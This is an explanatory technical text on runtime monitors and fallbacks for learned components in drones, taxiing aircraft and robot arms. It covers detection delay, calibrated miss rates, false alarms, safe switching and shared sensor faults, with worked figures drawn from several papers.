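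A different test suits image inputs, whose distribution nobody can write down. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* generates several variants of each input from a learned model of the training data and gives each a p-value, the share of calibration examples that look at least as strange. It then combines the p-values p₁ to p_n into

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε p_k^(ε−1) dε.

One p-value of 0.05 gives M = 1.8, which is unremarkable. Ten such values give M ≈ 2,100, because a run of mildly strange values is very improbable under the training distribution.

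### What the hedge has to cover in the meantime

Until the monitor signals, the drone flies with an undetected error, and only the hedge limits the damage.

The detection delay has little effect on the average cost. A constant bias b adds 3.6b² per step to the LQG controller's cost, but the delay shrinks in proportion to 1/b², so the total loss before detection is at most about 83 units for any bias. With the H-infinity gain, it is at most about 46. The H-infinity gain also adds 0.38 per step in normal flight, so the saving of 37 outweighs this increase only if a new bias appears more than about once per 100 steps. If shifts are rarer and only cost matters, the designer can keep the LQG gain and rely on the monitor.

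A hard limit changes this conclusion. Suppose a bias of 2 pushes the drone towards its ceiling, 4 units above the target. In the six steps before a typical alarm, the LQG drone hits the ceiling on roughly 60 per cent of flights, and the H-infinity drone on 13 per cent. If the H-infinity drone also flies 1 unit lower, its figure falls to under 1 per cent. The monitor would detect the bias on nearly all these flights, but often after the drone had hit the ceiling.

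The KL divergence, which sets the radius of an ambiguity set, can also be used to identify which errors a hedge needs to cover. For the risk-sensitive controller with s = 0.25, the worst-case error has a divergence of 0.14 per step, so even a test designed to detect that error needs about 80 steps. At s = 0.4, the divergence is 1.16 per step and the test needs about ten. Small errors therefore take the longest to detect and need a permanent hedge, while a hedge against large errors only has to last a few steps.

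### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

An alarm is useful only if the fallback can still keep the system safe. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres during a delay of 0.5 seconds. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres, so the vehicle needs at least 15 metres to stop before an obstacle. If the monitor needs 23 steps at ten steps per second, the delay is 2.3 seconds and the stopping distance is 33 metres.

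A slower vehicle covers less ground during the delay and brakes over a shorter distance. At 5 metres per second with the original delay, it needs only 5 metres to stop. In the aircraft demonstration that Cofer describes, the monitor can therefore give three commands: normal, slow and halt. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and avoids unnecessary stops on the runway.

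Some fallbacks are available only from certain states. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, consider a drone that loses its camera-based position estimate over a city. Landing is a sensible fallback over a field but not over a busy road. They define a recovery set as a region where a simple policy can keep the system safe without the lost information. For a landed drone, that policy is to leave the motors off.

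At every step, the planner computes an ordinary plan and a fallback plan that reaches the recovery set using only the remaining sensors. Both plans must start with the same input, so if the monitor raises an alarm one step later, the drone has already taken the first step of a valid fallback and can continue it.

Sinha and colleagues compared this with simpler designs in simulation, giving their own controller a perfect monitor. When vision failed during a landing, a tube controller with no fallback plan crashed, while theirs aborted the landing and flew away. In another test, a drone had to cross a road. With a controller that searched for a fallback only after the failure, the drone came down on the road. With the fallback-safe controller, it slowed down beforehand and crossed once the controller had found a plan that reached the far side. The drone gives up some speed on every flight to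 keep a fallback available, a drawback similar to that of a safety filter.

### How many faults the monitor misses

Sinha and colleagues also calibrate an imperfect monitor. They count an estimate as faulty once its error leaves a chosen set, and record the monitor's anomaly score at the first fault of each calibration run. With 99 recorded faults and an accepted miss rate δ of 5 per cent, the monitor signals whenever the score reaches the fifth-smallest of the 99. The probability of missing a fault is then at most

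δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV,

where n is the number of recorded faults and TV is the total variation distance between the fault data in calibration and in use. Without a shift, this is 6 per cent. To eliminate the shift that the controller itself would cause, they fly the calibration runs with the fallback-safe controller and trigger the fallback from the true error.

The bound does not limit false alarms. If faulty and healthy estimates have similar anomaly scores, a monitor with a 5 per cent miss rate will also signal at about 95 per cent of healthy steps. Calibrating for that miss rate also requires at least 20 real faults, so an engineer who has never seen the component fail cannot do it.

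The calibrated monitor was tested on a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera, using a network trained on clear mornings. In 20 runs without a fallback, rain started after 20 seconds and the aircraft ran off the runway every time. With the fallback, the monitor reportedly had a low false-alarm rate in unfamiliar conditions, using orders of magnitude fewer examples than the network's training.

Cofer's demonstration used the same kind of task. Boeing's main requirement for such a network, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), was to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Cofer's team deliberately used a poorly trained network, trained only on morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors slowed or halted the aircraft in time. Cofer gives no false-alarm or miss rates, so the demonstration suggests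 that the mechanism can work but doesn't show how reliable it is.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often monitors catch failures in robot arms. Their own monitor uses a linear readout, trained on the policy's internal features, to estimate how much of the task remains. It raises an alarm if the estimated progress falls too far behind that of the average successful run. They compared it with two versions of SAFE, a failure classifier from 2025, and with Robometer, a large vision-language model that estimates progress from video. The test set had 300 successful and 300 failed simulated runs. The table shows the share of failures each monitor caught at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

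| Monitor | Caught by mid-run | Caught by the end | Average first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress readout | 19% | 64% | 60% of the run |
| SAFE, feed-forward | 8% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE, recurrent | 37% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer | 8% | 33% | 67% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 34% | 72% | 56% |

Even the best monitor missed 23 per cent of failures, and most alarms came in the second half of the run. Part of the delay comes from the progress readout. If the alarm threshold is a lag of 20 per cent, a robot that gets stuck halfway won't trigger it until another fifth of a normal run has passed. Such an alarm can stop a robot that is repeating a failed grasp, but it may come too late to prevent a spill.

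Results on the real arm varied between tasks. The readout did worst at pouring coffee beans, where it scored 0.26, well below chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest this is because a few spilled beans hardly change the policy's features. They report that their readout had the best average score, 0.78, compared with 0.69 for FAIL-Detect, a monitor that models the density of the same features. But the plain means of the six task scores are 0.72 for the readout and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect. The reported averages may pool the data differently, and with only 20 runs per task, neither ranking is reliable.

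### Detection without a remedy

*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes detecting a shift from responding to it. A controller learned from camera images to make a simulated figure walk, and Zhao then made the figure's torso heavier. A simple detector using features from short image sequences caught more than 95 per cent of the shifted cases at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. It also worked on torso weights not in its calibration data.

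The controller's score fell to about 26 when the torso was three or five times heavier, compared with 975 under a milder change that it could handle. Zhao tried several ways to restore performance. Fine-tuning the controller lowered its score under normal conditions by 20 to 50 points, and a single learned correction for all conditions lowered it by 410. The best method left the original controller unchanged and added a separate correction for each known shift. This preserved normal performance but gained only 5 to 8 points under the heavier torso, so the figure still could not walk properly.

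The detector detected changes but could not identify them. Eight methods for distinguishing known shifts from new ones performed close to chance. A correction also needs consistent failures to learn from. With weaker motors, outcomes varied widely between runs, and the learned correction lowered the average score by 17 points, though this result was not statistically certain.

These results concern adaptation, and Zhao did not test a fallback that stops the system. A system can stop without knowing what changed, but it needs that knowledge to continue its task. A detector is therefore much more useful to an aircraft on a taxiway, which can stop, than to one in flight. Research on robot failures has a similar gap. *FailureSpot* (2026) identifies when a failure begins, but leaves intervention and recovery to future work.

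### False alarms and repeated switching

At ten steps per second, one false alarm per 100,000 steps means one every 2.8 hours. To get one per 1,000 hours, the designer needs N = 36 million. If residuals are independent, this raises the delay for a bias of 1 only from 23 to 35 steps, because the delay grows with the logarithm of N. Correlated residuals, which learned components often produce, can cause far more false alarms than the formula predicts.

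The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often the component fails. If a monitor catches 64 per cent of failures and raises an alarm on 5 per cent of successful runs, 41 per cent of its alarms are false when one run in ten fails, and 89 per cent when one run in a hundred fails. Operators who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the monitor, and an unnecessary halt on an active runway is also hazardous.

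Adding monitors reduces missed failures but can increase false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a 2024 monitor that combines a detector for erratic actions with a vision-language model that checks for lack of progress. The paper warns that raising an alarm whenever either one does can increase the risk of false alarms. If two independent monitors each have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and either can trigger the alarm, the combined rate is 9.75 per cent.

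After an alarm, the designer may want to return control to the component once conditions look normal. If the threshold for returning is the same as for leaving, noise can make the system switch back and forth, which can destabilise a loop even when both controllers are stable. This can happen with the two drone policies whose mixture was unstable. One moves the drone from (x₁, x₂) to (4x₂, 0) and the other moves it to (0, 4x₁). Used alone, each removes all error within two steps. If the system alternates between them at every step, a drone that starts at (0, 1) goes to (4, 0), then (0, 16), then (64, 0).

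Requiring the system to stay with each policy for at least two steps removes the problem here. Designers can also set a stricter threshold for returning to the learned policy than for leaving it. Nagarajan and colleagues let the designer choose the method but require attention to stable switching. In Cofer's design, the network may resume control when a separate test shows that the camera images resemble the training data.

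### Shared faults and unsafe fallbacks

A monitor that uses the same sensor as the component may fail along with it. Cofer's aircraft therefore has monitors based on satellite positioning, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and selects the one with the highest confidence. These monitors are not fully independent. The image-processing monitor periodically resets the satellite-based position, so a dirty lens that causes errors in the network's output could also corrupt the monitor meant to detect them.

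Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, test how much independence between ensemble members matters. Each network receives a different random subset of the sensors, so a broken sensor misleads only some of them. During operation, the ensemble combines the networks' proposed actions, weighted by each network's confidence, and trains all the networks towards the combined action. In simulation, these ensembles recovered close to their original performance after a sensor shift, while ensembles whose members all received every sensor did not recover, since the fault reached every member. The method still relies on misled networks outputting low confidence, because a confidently wrong network keeps its influence on the combined action.

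The conditions that make the learned component fail can also make the fallback fail. Rain that obscures a camera's view also makes the road slippery. If it halves the braking deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared, the vehicle that needed 15 metres to stop now needs 25, and a switch designed for dry roads comes 10 metres too late. The guarantee of Sinha and colleagues likewise depends on the remaining sensors staying accurate and disturbances staying within known limits. Designers should test the fallback in the conditions that trigger it, including any errors in the dynamics model.

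### Dividing the work between hedge and monitor

The designer must decide which errors the controller tolerates and which trigger the fallback. Sinha and colleagues use one error bound for both decisions. A larger bound makes ordinary operation more cautious, and a smaller one triggers the fallback more often.

Suppose the drone has an exact sensor, its H-infinity controller tolerates errors up to W, and a perfect monitor signals any larger error. The ceiling is 4 units above the target, and the planned path must stay W below it. With noise of variance 1, the choices are as follows.

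| Bound W | Highest planned path | Fallbacks in normal flight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 units above target | One in 22 steps |
| 3 | 1 unit above target | One in 370 steps |
| 4 | At the target | One in 16,000 steps |

If the fallback is a minor interruption, such as a brief hover, W = 3 may be reasonable. If it ends the mission, the designer will want W = 4 or a less noisy component. An adversary who knows the threshold can stay below it, and then only the worst-case bound limits the harm.

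The monitor can also adjust the hedge without switching controllers. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (Nuchkrua and Boonto, 2026) widens the safety margin in proportion to surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the latest observation. For the drone with noise of variance 1, surprise rises from 1.4 at a residual of 1 to 5.4 at a residual of 3, so the margin almost quadruples. The drone therefore keeps a large margin only when its model fails, and a small one in calm air.

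The margin widens only after the first bad prediction, so the ordinary margin still has to cover that prediction's error. Nuchkrua and Boonto assume that surprise is never negative, but if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a perfect prediction has a surprise of −1.4. The designer would need to set a minimum margin, or the formula would let the drone plan a path above its ceiling.
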